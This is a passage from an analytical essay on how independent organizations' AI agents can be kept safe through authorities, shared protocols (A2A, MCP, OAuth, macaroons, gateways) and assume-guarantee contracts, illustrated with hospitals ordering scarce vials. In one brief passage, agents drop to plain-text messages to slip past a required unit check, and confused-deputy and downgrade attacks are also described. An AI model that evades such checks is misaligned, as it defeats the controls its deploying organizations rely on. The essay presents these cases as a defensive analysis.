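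The second case is a gravel quarry where eight autonomous haulers carry crushed rock. A central server assigns their missions and manages traffic, and a person can take over any hauler by remote control. In *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat applied STPA to a simplified version of that handover and found 15 unsafe control actions in a first session. One was an unintended order to release a hauler to remote control, which could leave the hauler moving with nobody in control.

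They then simulated the same handover with a Petri net, a diagram in which markers move between circles that represent states, and found a problem that their STPA had missed. If the operator hands a hauler back to the server by mistake and immediately asks for it again, the server may already have ordered the hauler into automatic mode. With a delay on the radio link, the hauler then receives conflicting orders. In the simulation, the hauler had markers in both the automatic and the remote state. A real hauler can't be in both, but Baumgart and colleagues took the result as a warning that it could enter the wrong one.

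Baumgart and colleagues attribute the omission to the way STPA examines one control action at a time. That may be too harsh, since STPA's fourth step includes checking whether a controller's process model is out of date, and another team might have found the mismatch by hand. The more useful finding is that the server and the hauler had conflicting information about who was in control, even though the system had a central server. Two organizations' agents could develop the same mismatch, even under a common authority.

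The quarry's designers could act on the result because they were still developing the system. They could add feedback for critical messages, or a safe state, on both sides of the link. *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (Redmond, 2007) used the US Ballistic Missile Defense System to test a method for finding hazards that arise between systems. That system is in broadly the same position, because its radars, ships and interceptors serve one country's military, which can order changes to any of them.

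Redmond's types of hazard fit AI agents well. A resource hazard arises when members compete for something there isn't enough of, as the hospitals do. An interoperability hazard arises when the receiver interprets information differently from the sender, as with the 18 boxes. But somebody could impose the findings only in the quarry and missile defense cases, which have the least in common with four independent companies. The haulers hardly pass Maier's test of independence, since they depend on the server for their missions. Platooning is the closest parallel, and there the analysis produced requirements that nobody had yet secured agreement on. These studies show that analysts can find hazards between systems and write sensible requirements, but in none of them does a new authority impose such requirements on independent owners.

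### Candidates for the role

A marketplace operator is the easiest candidate to imagine, because it already sets conditions for anyone who wants to trade. If the two hospitals and the distributor had to trade through one, the operator could run a reservation service, a mediating system in Axelsson's sense, that accepts orders only in vials and subtracts each promised quantity from a single count. This would prevent both the double promise and the mix-up over boxes, and neither hospital would need to know about the other. The operator could also remove a seller that made promises outside the service.

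This works only if the operator sees everything that draws on the stock. If the distributor also sells by telephone, or the warehouse company releases vials to another seller, the count is wrong again. An operator that earns a fee on each sale may also be slow to suspend a large distributor, and has no particular reason to care which hospital's patients need the drug most. The operator can readily enforce the constraint on promised vials, but enforcing the constraint on getting them to the right patients requires someone with a medical purpose.

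A federation could supply that purpose. A region's hospitals, distributors and warehouse companies might agree on what counts as an emergency, who checks each claim and how much stock to hold back. In a year without shortages, no hospital would know whether it was more likely to give up vials or receive them, so all of them might accept a rule they would reject during a crisis. Getting Hospital A to obey the rule during a shortage would be harder. Maier advises designers to build incentives for cooperation into the system, so that each participant gains more by staying than by leaving. Hospital A would need to value the federation's future help more than the vials it must give up today.

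International civil aviation shows how much a federation can achieve when its members are strong. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, adopts standards that national governments implement. A government may depart from a standard if it notifies the organization. But other governments have to recognize its certificates for aircraft and crews only if the rules behind them meet the minimum standards, so a country with lax rules risks losing access to other countries' airspace. Leveson adds that many of aviation's most effective safety improvements have involved its social and organizational parts, not just the aircraft.

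A federation of companies could use the same method and accept an agent's promises only if the organization that deployed it had passed an agreed inspection. But companies have weaker means of enforcement than aviation's members, which are states that control their airspace and can ground an airline by law. The federation could expel a member or sue it for breach of contract, and a distributor with the only supply of a drug may not fear either.

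A regulator can bind organizations that would never join. It could require all sellers of scarce medicines, including those that sell by telephone, to reserve stock before promising it. But it would have to learn about interactions that even the participants see only in part. Axelsson also observes that some companies update their software daily or even hourly, and that conventional risk analysis is hard to fit into that schedule. A regulator could hardly approve each version of each agent. It could more easily require an outcome, here that sellers do not promise stock they lack, and inspect the records. Even then, its powers would normally end at the border, and the distributor could be in another country.

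Maier advises anyone in these positions to choose carefully what to control. Someone who tries to control too much will fail for lack of authority, and if they control too little, the parts no longer work as a system. For the vials, this favors firm rules about units and reservations, and no rules about which language model a hospital uses.

### Public law in late 2026

Public law already controls organizations that share data, and Axelsson draws the European Union's data protection law as a control structure. Governments constrain the organizations that own systems, and each organization controls its own system. The threat of a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of annual turnover gives governments some power to enforce those constraints. The structure works less well when several systems combine. A person may think of themselves as a customer of one organization, which needs their consent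 to share data with the others. The request for consent has to be short and easy to understand, even though the relationships it describes may be complicated.

The EU's AI Act also assigns duties to particular organizations. Its main categories are the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The provider of a system that the Act classes as high-risk must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply tools or components for it, except some open-source suppliers. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its obligations.

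These duties follow the supply chain of a single system. They suit a hospital that buys an ordering agent built on another company's model, because each company's contribution ends up in one product. But the distributor's agent is Hospital A's counterparty, with its own provider and deployer. Both sides could meet their duties under the Act and still disagree about what 18 means. An agent that orders stock would probably not count as high-risk anyway, so the stricter duties might not apply to either side.

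The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in the United States, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). A hospital harmed by the distributor's agent might then have a claim against the company that developed the model. Liability would give developers a reason to build more careful models. It is less clear how the rule would apply to the double promise, because a court would first have to find an unintended action. In that case, the agent read the stock figure correctly, and the warehouse company's server reported exactly what was on the shelves.

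Under both approaches, the law can reach every organization in the example without making any of them responsible for the total number of vials promised. To fill that gap, a legislature would have to make a specific party, such as the operator of a medicines marketplace, responsible for a particular kind of interaction. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they wrote their report partly to show policymakers which gaps neither individual organizations nor voluntary coalitions can close. A duty of this kind would be one way to close such a gap.

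### Agents on the open internet

The main objection to this approach is that no marketplace, federation or regulator has authority over every agent on the open internet. Anyone can publish an agent card, and the organization behind it may be impossible to identify or based in a country whose courts will not cooperate. An authority that covers only willing members seems to leave out the agents that most need control.

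Supporters of this view can reply that an authority doesn't need to govern every agent if the organizations it does govern can refuse to deal with the rest. Hospital A doesn't have to accept messages from unknown agents. It can restrict its agent to counterparties in a marketplace or federation whose rules it trusts, and a regulator could require this of hospitals that use agents to buy medicines. Reid and colleagues describe two settings for organizations in open environments. In one, the agent's operating scope is locked down. In the other, general-purpose agents take part in polycentric governance, which has several independent authorities and none above the others. The Internet's service providers relied on a similar power to refuse. Maier notes that there were few backbone providers, so a small group could induce everyone else to follow its lead.

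Refusal is a form of control, and it answers much of the objection. It protects the hospital from strangers' messages, but not from what strangers do to the things it depends on. An outsider can still buy everything in the warehouse, so the authority would have to govern access to the stock as well as messages about it.

The restriction also has drawbacks, as Maier's comparison of the telephone system and the Internet shows. Telephone companies could guarantee the quality of a call because they strictly controlled every layer of the network. Developers of Internet voice calls could not, but they needed nobody's permission to launch the service. IBM's centrally controlled computer network had largely fallen out of favor by 1998 because it could not adapt to the services users wanted. If agents may meet only in governed settings, new kinds of exchange will have to wait for an operator's approval,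 and small suppliers that can't afford an inspection may lose customers. Operators will also gain power over everyone who has to trade through them.

A single gatekeeper can also fail. If the reservation service goes down, every hospital that depends on it stops ordering at once. Maier recommends that systems of systems remain useful when they lose a part, and gives the example of air defenses that can fall back to a lone gunner with binoculars. Similarly, a hospital could fall back to having a pharmacist order by telephone.

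The pharmacist would also be needed when the governed setting works perfectly but has no vials left. A small distributor outside it may have 30 vials, but Hospital B's agent is not allowed to ask. The rule has kept agents from promising more vials than are in stock, but it has also stopped one from finding the drug for a patient. Somebody would need the authority to make an exception and enough time to check that the distributor and its vials are real.

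## View two: put the constraints in protocols and shared infrastructure

Protocols can constrain agents beyond the reach of any marketplace or regulator, because agents can't exchange anything without a common protocol. A constraint built into that protocol would apply to Hospital A's agent and the distributor's agent even if their developers had never met and no authority knew that either agent existed.

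Shared protocols also scale better than contracts. If a thousand organizations settled safety rules by contract, each of the 499,500 pairs would need its own agreement. With a shared protocol, each organization implements the rules once. Ordinary software can check these rules outside the language model, so if the distributor replaced its agent's model, the agent's messages would still have to pass the same checks.

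*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for this view. It defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents themselves, that shape how agents interact with their surroundings. If training an agent to behave well is like driver training, this infrastructure is like traffic lights and speed cameras. Agents could avoid counterparties that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers warn users about sites that lack HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol.

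Chan and colleagues divide this infrastructure into three functions. Attribution connects actions and properties to a particular agent, user or organization, which improves a controller's process model. Interaction infrastructure shapes what agents can do with their counterparties, and so limits their control actions. Response infrastructure detects harmful actions and helps remedy them, which requires feedback and a means of correction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm as the less mature part.

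### Signed cards and agent identifiers

In A2A, a company can sign its agent card so that others can detect changes to it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the company's software first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same content always produces the same string. It then signs that string with a private key. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key, which it can fetch from an address given in the signature. The check fails if even one character of the card has changed.

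A valid signature proves only that the holder of some key signed the card. An impostor could copy the distributor's card, substitute a different address for orders, sign the result with a new key and direct clients to that key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, explains that the client therefore needs its own policy on which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a signer withdraws a key. A2A does not require companies to sign their cards, and it only recommends that clients check any signatures present.

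AG2's *card signing*, documentation for an agent framework, describes a client that goes further than the protocol requires by also checking cards from registries and from its own stored copies. The client accepts a card if at least one signature is valid, so a company can sign with both its old and new keys while customers switch over. Signed cards make the process model in Hospital A's agent more reliable about who runs the other agent, but they provide no feedback about what that agent does with an order.

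Someone also has to connect the agent to a person or company that can answer for it, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. This involves authenticating the legal identity and linking it to the agent or its actions. They compare it to license plates and vehicle registries. The identity need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when, for example, a court needs it. In STAMP's terms, identity binding supplies the accountability that should accompany each responsibility.

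An agent identifier marks a single running instance of an agent, with its own memory, tools and user, and can link any agents that instance creates back to it. Suppose a distributor limits each hospital to 60 vials during a shortage, and Hospital A's agent creates three helpers that each order 60. Without linked identifiers, the helpers look like three customers. If all three identifiers lead back to Hospital A, the distributor can apply the limit to the hospital as a whole.

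*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents that nobody registered in advance. An investigator puts a distinctive marker, called a canary, into material that the agent will read, and the agent's vendor searches its records for the marker. Markers made of unusual words worked almost perfectly when the owner was not trying to hide. For owners who are trying to hide, the researchers use markers that depend on the meaning of the text and survive paraphrasing. The method requires a vendor with records to search, so it may not work for an agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's hardware.

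These methods also reduce anonymity. Chan and colleagues warn that this can endanger people and discourage whistleblowing, and that an attacker could use an agent's identifier to target its user. These risks matter more for an agent that helps a patient ask about a disease than for a hospital's purchasing agent, because the hospital has no reason to be anonymous to its supplier.

### Permission to act

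Knowing who an agent represents doesn't settle what it may do. For that, MCP uses OAuth, the web's common system for letting a program act within limits on someone's behalf. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange, which for Hospital A's agent and the warehouse company's tool server would go as follows:

1. The hospital's client calls the tool server without a token, a piece of data that proves permission. The server refuses and points the client to a file naming its authorization server, the program that issues tokens.
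2. The client looks up the authorization server's details, records its identity and identifies itself, preferably by giving a web address where the authorization server can read a description of the client.
3. Someone at the hospital approves the request in a browser. The authorization server returns a code, and the client compares the sender's identity with the one it recorded.
4. The client exchanges the code for a token that is valid only at the warehouse company's tool server.
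5. The client attaches the token to every call, and the tool server checks it every time.

A token carries scopes, which name the actions it permits. The warehouse company could define one scope for reading stock levels and another for reserving vials. If the agent tries to reserve vials with a read-only token, the server rejects the request and lists the scopes required, and the client can then ask the user to approve a broader token. Authorization therefore limits which control actions a controller can take in a control loop, even if the language model generates a request for a different one.

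The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorization optional, and servers that run on the user's own machine get their credentials in other ways. Large organizations can now manage authorization centrally through an MCP extension that lets a company's identity provider, the system that handles its employees' logins, grant access to tool servers. Hospital A's administrators could use it to decide which servers the hospital's agents can reach, instead of leaving the choice to each employee.

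Under MCP's rules, a tool server must reject tokens issued for other servers and must not pass them on. If the distributor ran a tool server, it could not take Hospital A's token and use it at the warehouse. This prevents one kind of abuse, but the distributor has to act at the warehouse under its own name, so the warehouse company may never learn which hospital is behind an order.

A server that acts for many callers poses another risk, which security engineers call the confused deputy. The server has broad powers, and a caller with few powers may trick it into using them. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to check, on every call, that the caller owns the item it asks about, so that another caller can't cancel Hospital B's reservation just by knowing its number.

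Delegation is harder, because authority then has to pass through several agents. Hospital A's agent might create a helper to buy from a particular supplier, and the helper should receive less authority than the agent has. A design called macaroons, which Google researchers published in 2014, shows how a token can narrow at each step. It uses a function, HMAC, that combines a secret key with some text to produce a code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. With *k* as the issuer's secret key, the chain might be:

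- *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, "Hospital A")
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "at most 60 vials")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "only before Friday")

The hospital's agent holds *s*₁. It adds the deadline, computes *s*₂ and gives the helper *s*₂ with the list of limits. The helper can add more limits in the same way, but it can't remove the deadline, because it would need *s*₁ to do that. The issuer knows *k*, so it can recompute the chain, confirm that nobody has removed a limit and check the order against each limit.

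Permissions can only shrink along such a chain, but the total they allow can still grow. If the agent gives the same token to two helpers, each can order 60 vials without breaking its own limit, so together they can order 120. To prevent this, the issuer has to keep a running total of all orders made under the original token.

Agents from different organizations still need a common way to check these chains. *A2A Trust* (Trujillo, 2026) states that no current standard defines how a server can verify that one agent legitimately created another and that the new agent's permissions have not grown. It proposes signed templates for agents, a traceable chain from each agent back to its template, and a rule that servers refuse any request that fails a check. This is one individual's proposal in the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft format, not an agreed standard.

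### Typed messages, signed tools and gateways

Checking an agent's identity and permissions does not check the content of its order. Typed messages allow some of that content to be checked, because they must fit a schema. Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs to their tools. If a tool has an output schema, the server must follow it, but the client is only advised to check that the output fits. The July 2026 version lets schemas use the full vocabulary of the standard they are written in (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A schema could therefore include a conditional rule, such as requiring the number of vials per box whenever the unit is "box".

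A2A can do something similar through extensions. Jones and Blount explain that an agent can mark an extension as required in its card, and the interaction then goes ahead only if both sides understand it. The distributor could require a medicines extension in which every order has a quantity, a unit and a latest useful delivery time. Schemas and extensions standardize the form of control actions and feedback, but the agents are still responsible for filling in the fields correctly.

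Agents also depend on tool descriptions, which signatures can protect as they protect agent cards. A publisher could sign a tool's description, and the hospital's host could store the approved version and refuse any change until someone has reviewed it. This keeps a stranger from quietly altering part of the agent's process model. But the signature doesn't cover the tool's behavior, so the warehouse company could change how its server counts stock without changing the signed description.

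A registry's operator can also judge which agents and tools deserve trust. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) includes registration and vetting among the four pillars of a secure network of agents. A registry's value depends on how well its operator checks entries. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that sites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

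A gateway is a program that receives messages before they reach an agent or a tool server and can block them. Of all these mechanisms, it comes closest to being a controller. Model Context Protocol explains that since July 2026, MCP messages sent over the web have had to show the method and the tool's name in a header, the outer part of the message, so that gateways can act on them without opening the rest. A server's developer can also choose inputs to be copied into the header if they are whole numbers, text or yes-or-no values. If the quantity is copied there, the warehouse company's gateway could block any reservation above 50 vials. But a gateway can check only the traffic that its owner sends through it, so this one has no information about an order that Hospital A places elsewhere.

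There is some evidence that arrangements like these help inside a company. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) compared five designs on 10,000 business tasks. An ungoverned swarm of small agents achieved safe success on 23.1 percent of the tasks, while agents connected through published contracts, registries and policies achieved it on 58.8 percent. A design with many controls but poorly divided responsibilities scored lower, at 50.8 percent. deVadoss's own design, which settles each agent's responsibilities before adding controls, scored highest, at 70.6 percent. The comparison assumes a single company that can assign those responsibilities.

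### What a protocol can enforce

Together, these mechanisms can enforce a message's format, verify its sender's identity and permission, and ensure that a record is kept. In each case, a program can decide whether to accept a message using only the message and data it already holds, but many safety constraints depend on other information.

A protocol can't ensure that agents mean the same thing by the same field. A schema can require the unit "vial", but if Hospital A's agent takes the number 18 from a catalog that counts boxes and writes "vial" beside it, the order still passes. Requiring a unit is still worthwhile, because it forces each developer to decide what the number means and gives the agent a chance to notice the difference. If the agent misses it, someone could still find the mistake by comparing the unit on the order with the hospital's catalog.

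Protocols also cannot check a user's intent. MCP's overview requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, but a call looks the same whether the user read the request carefully, clicked without reading or never saw it. Model Context Protocol's draft of the July 2026 version states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and says developers should build the safeguards into their applications. The preceding version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) contains the same sentence.

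The July release also shifted critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. Two months earlier, the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), had listed gaps to close before MCP could be used safely where security is critical.

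The remaining weakness is that orders can each be permitted and still break the constraint together. Suppose the protocol allowed at most *c* vials per order. Then *n* orders could total *n* × *c*, so the rule would protect a stock of 100 only if *c* were no more than 100/*n*. For two orders, the limit would be 50. Hospital A, which needs 60, would then go short even if Hospital B wanted nothing, and a third order of 50 would break the constraint anyway. No fixed limit on single messages solves this when the number of customers can grow, so something has to keep a running total across all customers.

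### The hospital example under shared rules

The warehouse company is well placed to keep this count because it holds the vials. It could add a reservation tool to its server and release vials only against a reservation number. The distributor would then have to reserve vials before promising them, and the hospitals' agents could insist on seeing the number. The warehouse company would need no authority over the hospitals, as long as nobody could get the vials any other way.

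Similar rules could address the other failures, at least in part:

| Failure | Rule that software could check | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The distributor promises 120 vials from a stock of 100 | A promise needs a reservation number, and each reservation reduces the available stock | Vials that leave the warehouse without a reservation |
| Hospital A orders boxes and the distributor counts vials | Every order states a unit from a fixed list | An agent that states the wrong unit |
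| The distributor confirms an order too late | An order lapses at its latest useful delivery time | Whether another supplier can deliver in time |
| The distributor holds vials for canceled operations | Reservations expire unless the hospital renews them | An agent that renews them automatically |
| A hospital exaggerates its need | The hospital signs a statement of how many patients are waiting | Whether the statement is true |

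Like a marketplace's rules, these constraints do little to get the vials to the right patients, because a reservation system serves whoever reserves first. If Hospital A reserves 60 vials as a precaution and Hospital B has an emergency an hour later, Hospital B may run short even though every message followed the rules.

Chan and colleagues discuss commitment devices, a stronger form of promise that enforces an agreement once certain conditions are met. For instance, a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, could hold Hospital A's payment and release it when the vials arrive. They point out that such a program needs a reliable digital source for any fact about the physical world. Here the facts would come from the warehouse company's stock count and someone's confirmation of delivery, so the contract could be no more accurate than those reports.

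### Law-governed interaction

Rules on messages can control a total across agents without a central count. *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000), by the Rutgers computer scientists Naftaly Minsky and Victoria Ungureanu, describes an older way to do this. A group of agents adopts a common law, written as a program. Each agent sends and receives messages only through a controller, trusted software that runs beside it and enforces the law. The law covers only the agents' interactions, so they can have different makers and work internally in any way.

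Each controller holds a copy of the law and a small record about its own agent. When the agent sends a message, or one arrives for it, the controller applies the law to the message and the record. It may then pass the message on, block it, change it or update the record. Each decision uses only information the controller already has, so the controllers don't have to consult a central server, and the system can grow without one.

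Suppose two distributors, East and West, sell from the same stock of 100 vials. The law gives East's controller a balance of 60 and West's a balance of 40. A controller lets a promise through only if its balance covers the promised quantity, which it then subtracts. A distributor can transfer part of its balance to the other, and its controller subtracts the amount before the other controller adds it. Together the distributors can never promise more than 100 vials, even though neither controller knows the other's balance. If a transfer message gets lost, some vials stay in stock but nobody is entitled to promise them. The constraint on promises still holds, but a patient could be left without the drug.

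In STAMP's terms, this supplies controllers that all enforce the same constraint, each with an accurate process model of its own share. The hospital example lacks such controllers. The approach works for quantities that agents can divide and hand over, such as vials or money. A law that sent vials to the patients in greatest need would require medical facts that no controller has.

The scheme also depends on who runs the controllers. If East ran its own, it could raise its balance and promise vials it didn't have. The members need an operator they all trust, or hardware that can prove which program it is running. Every sale has to go through the system, as with a marketplace's reservation service.

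Whoever forms the group writes the law, and an agent joins by accepting it. For the vials, the founder might be the warehouse company, a hospital association or one of the distributors. The method ensures that members follow the law, but it doesn't help anyone choose a fair law or persuade East to join if East could sell more outside the group.

### A design with separate powers

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, presents a more elaborate design in the same spirit. Ruan's complaint is that in existing systems a single agent can plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. The proposed remedy divides these powers into three branches:

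- Legislation sets the goals and limits of each task and records them in smart contracts.
- Execution does the work inside secure hardware that keeps other programs out and can prove which program is running.
- Adjudication checks the result independently before anyone releases it or takes a step that can't be undone. It can refer disputes to a body whose members decide through rules on a blockchain.

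Unlike a controller with a fixed law, the design can revise its law after a failure. When the system detects a violation, an enforcement institution applies sanctions, which can include taking a deposit from the offending agent. A political institution then updates the shared rules for the whole network. The upper levels of STAMP's hierarchy serve the same function.

Adjudication would be the most useful branch for the hospitals. An independent checker could compare Hospital A's order with the distributor's promise before either became binding. The checker would need access to both organizations' catalogs to catch the confusion over 18 boxes, and nobody currently has that access.

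Ruan supports the design with a worked example on paper of a cross-border financial settlement, not with a running system. Ruan's case for enforcement outside the agents rests partly on a 2025 benchmark in which combined attacks on agents succeeded 84.3 percent of the time. Newer models may resist such attacks better, and the figure supports outside enforcement in general more than it supports this particular design. Ruan also works for the NetX Foundation, and the design relies on the foundation's blockchain and digital token.

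Each task's contracts set limits for that task, the political institution writes rules for everyone, and a blockchain organization governs the wider economy of agents. Ruan acknowledges that more theory is needed on when all participants would have reason to accept such an organization's decisions. For example, a hospital that lost a dispute over scarce vials might reasonably ask who gave the organization's members the right to decide.

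### When agents settle for weaker rules

Agents that can choose among formats may be able to avoid a constraint by switching formats. Chan and colleagues describe a protocol in which agents use ordinary language to agree on more structured formats, which makes later exchanges more efficient. Agents could also switch from a structured format back to ordinary language. If the distributor's agent rejects an order because the unit is missing, Hospital A's agent might find that a plain-text message gets the order accepted. Both agents would then have completed their tasks without the check on units.

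MCP contains a small example of a permitted fallback. In the third step of authorization, the client checks that the reply came from the server it had chosen. The client skips this check if the server never announced that it identifies itself in replies and the reply contains no identity. This rule keeps older servers working, but the specification's maintainers expect a future version to require the identity. Until then, clients have less protection when they use servers that don't identify themselves.

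The web has had more serious trouble with fallbacks. In 2014, researchers at Google described an attack called POODLE. An attacker who could interfere with a connection made the browser fall back to an encryption protocol from 1996, even though both sides supported something better, and then exploited the old protocol's flaws. The remedy was for browsers and websites to stop accepting the old protocol.

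Agents would need a similar minimum. The distributor could mark its medicines extension as required and have a gateway refuse every order without it, however urgent the accompanying text. The decision would then be made by software that has no sale to complete. Agents might still gradually adopt shorthand within the permitted fields, and Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents may become unreadable to people. Allowing only listed values where possible can limit this, though agents could still use shorthand in a free-text field for special instructions.

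### Who writes the protocols

Someone has to set a minimum, and governments have begun to take part. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports industry-led standards, community-developed open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its early work was mostly consultation, including a request for comments on agent security and a paper from NIST's cybersecurity center on how existing identity and authorization standards could apply to agents.

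This work addresses identification and delegated permissions, which are the parts that protocols handle best. A common method for checking both would help the distributor recognize that three helpers act for the same hospital. But NIST is not a regulator, and companies generally follow its standards voluntarily unless a law or a customer's contract requires them. A general standard for agents also wouldn't define "reservation" or "emergency" for the medicines trade, so people who know that trade would have to write an extension.

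Those people would have their own interests. Chan and colleagues warn that organizations can design protocols that benefit them financially but harm others, such as when businesses funded by advertising make it hard for agents to block advertisements. If the largest distributors wrote the medicines extension, they might leave out a field showing how much stock they had already promised, because competitors could learn from it. Hospitals would then lack the figure they need even if every order followed the protocol.

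## View three: each organization guarantees its own part

A hospital can change its own ordering agent today, but it can't make distributors add a field to a shared protocol. Each organization controls only its own agent. On this view, the safety of the whole system therefore has to come from guarantees that each organization makes about its own part and can keep no matter what its counterparties do.

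Hospital A can guarantee, for instance, that its agent never orders more than 60 vials a day. Ordinary software between the language model and the network can count the vials and block any order that would exceed the limit. The guarantee still holds if the distributor replaces its model, misreports its stock or turns out to be an impostor. Hospital A can make this guarantee without anyone's agreement, and its own engineers can test it. If the agent does order 70 vials, Hospital A is clearly responsible for fixing the fault. Neither a central authority nor a common protocol can offer such a guarantee in an open environment, where some counterparties accept no rules.

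### Promise theory

Mark Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004 to describe CFEngine, a system of autonomous programs that manage computers in data centers. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies the theory to people and AI agents and gives its basic rule: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." In this theory, a promise is a declaration of intended behavior and doesn't require a mind. Burgess's examples include programming interfaces and door handles.

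An offer has an effect only if the other side promises to accept it. If the distributor offers up to 100 vials and Hospital A accepts up to 60, only the overlap, up to 60 vials, can pass between them. Burgess calls trying to force acceptance an "imposition" and considers it a poor way to get cooperation, because the receiver may not notice it or may have no reason to comply.

In *A static Theory of Promises*, Bergstra and Burgess (2008) compared promises with obligations and found promises simpler and more effective at reducing uncertainty about what several agents will do. The hospital example suggests why. Hospital A learns little from a rule that the distributor must keep a running total if nobody can enforce it, whereas a promise to keep one comes from the company that controls the software. The distributor can still break its promise, or promise too much. Burgess's example of over-promising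 is 10 parking spaces for 20 cars. The drivers can resolve this by taking turns, but two patients who need the same vial can't.

Burgess also proposes a principle of responsibility, the Downstream Principle, which holds that whoever receives a promise has the final say over the outcome. A client whose supplier fails could have found a second supplier or planned for the failure. This is sound engineering advice for Hospital A, which can keep a reserve of the drug, but it is less convincing as an account of who is to blame when only one distributor has the drug. Burgess accepts that an agent with no alternative supplier has effectively given up its independence. The principle is also less convincing when applied to the patient, who is furthest downstream but chose none of the suppliers.

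### Assume-guarantee contracts

Most useful guarantees are conditional. The distributor can't deliver vials that the warehouse company doesn't have, so its guarantee has to include an assumption about the warehouse. Engineers express this as an assume-guarantee contract. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines these contracts with sets. It starts from the set of all possible behaviors, which in the example would be every possible history of orders, promises and deliveries. A property is the subset of behaviors that meet some criterion, and a component is the subset it can display.

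A contract is a pair of properties, *C* = (*A*, *G*), where *A* is the assumption and *G* the guarantee. A component is a valid environment if all its behaviors lie in *A*. A component is a valid implementation if, in every such environment, it produces only behaviors in *G*. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) writes this condition on implementations as *A* ⇒ *G*. A guarantee that holds whatever the counterparty does corresponds to a contract whose *A* contains every behavior.

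A contract is stronger if it assumes less or guarantees more. An agent that meets a stronger contract can replace one that met a weaker contract without anyone rechecking the rest of the system. The distributor could therefore change its language model as long as the new agent met the old contract.

Suppose two organizations have the contracts (*A*₁, *G*₁) and (*A*₂, *G*₂), and the whole system needs the property *P*. The contracts establish *P* under these conditions:

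- Each organization's agent really does implement its contract.
- Each assumption is true, because of either the other contract's guarantee or a fact about the outside world.
- The two guarantees together allow only behaviors in *P*, that is, *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ⊆ *P*.

A further condition applies when each assumption depends on the other's guarantee.

Each organization can work independently on the first condition, but only someone who knows both guarantees and has a definition of *P* can check the third. Incer and colleagues explain that engineers developed these contracts partly for companies that assemble products from suppliers' parts. Such a company splits its specification for the whole product into two contracts that together meet it, then builds one part and orders the other from a supplier. In the hospital example, no company has a specification for the whole system.

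### Two promises of 60 units

Suppose each of two hospitals promises to order at most 60 units, and the distributor accepts every order. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of units they order. The guarantees are *a* ≤ 60 and *b* ≤ 60, with no assumptions. The warehouse holds 100 units, so the system property is *a* + *b* ≤ 100. If both hospitals order 60, they keep their promises, but the total is 120, which violates the system property.

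The third condition has failed because the two guarantees allow a combination that the system property forbids. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that, for groups of learning agents, a contract can certify safety only if the local obligations together entail the global objective. More testing of either hospital's agent would not reveal the problem, because each agent would pass every test of its own guarantee.

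One fix is to give each hospital a quota of 50 units, which limits the total to 100. Unequal quotas such as 60 and 40 would also work. Both hospitals have to agree to the quotas, so they first have to learn that they share a supplier. They have to agree on new quotas whenever a third hospital starts ordering or the stock falls to 80. Until they do, the total can exceed the stock even if every hospital keeps its promise.

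The other repair is for the distributor to check each order. Its agent keeps a running total *t* of the units it has promised and accepts an order for *q* units only if *t* + *q* does not exceed the stock. The promised total then stays within the stock whatever the hospitals order. The hospitals need not promise anything or know about each other. Only the distributor has to agree to run the check, though the hospitals have to accept that it may refuse their orders.

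This repair works only if the stock figure is correct and nobody else sells from the same stock, so the warehouse company has to agree to guarantee both. A smaller group of companies, rather than the hospitals, now needs an agreement, and these companies are more likely to know one another.

In contract theory, an operation called the quotient can be used to calculate what the missing check has to do. It takes the specification for the whole system and the contracts already in place, and returns the least demanding contract that would complete the system. For a stock of 100 and two promises of 60, it returns a contract that assumes neither hospital orders more than 60 and guarantees that promises total no more than 100. Whoever does the calculation still has to know both hospitals' contracts, and the distributor has to be willing to adopt the result.

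The formulas also assume that both sides mean the same thing by "unit". A hospital that counts in boxes of five could order 300 vials and still keep its promise. Burgess explains that autonomous agents each have an internal language, and no authority can align these languages without the agents' consent. A small vocabulary can be precise only if both sides have agreed on the same version. A larger one lets agents explain what they mean but doesn't guarantee that they will understand each other.

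### Circular assumptions

Suppose neither hospital wants to accept a quota unless the other does. Hospital A promises to order at most 50 vials if Hospital B does the same, and Hospital B makes the matching promise. As logical implications, the contracts are:

- *b* ≤ 50 ⇒ *a* ≤ 50
- *a* ≤ 50 ⇒ *b* ≤ 50

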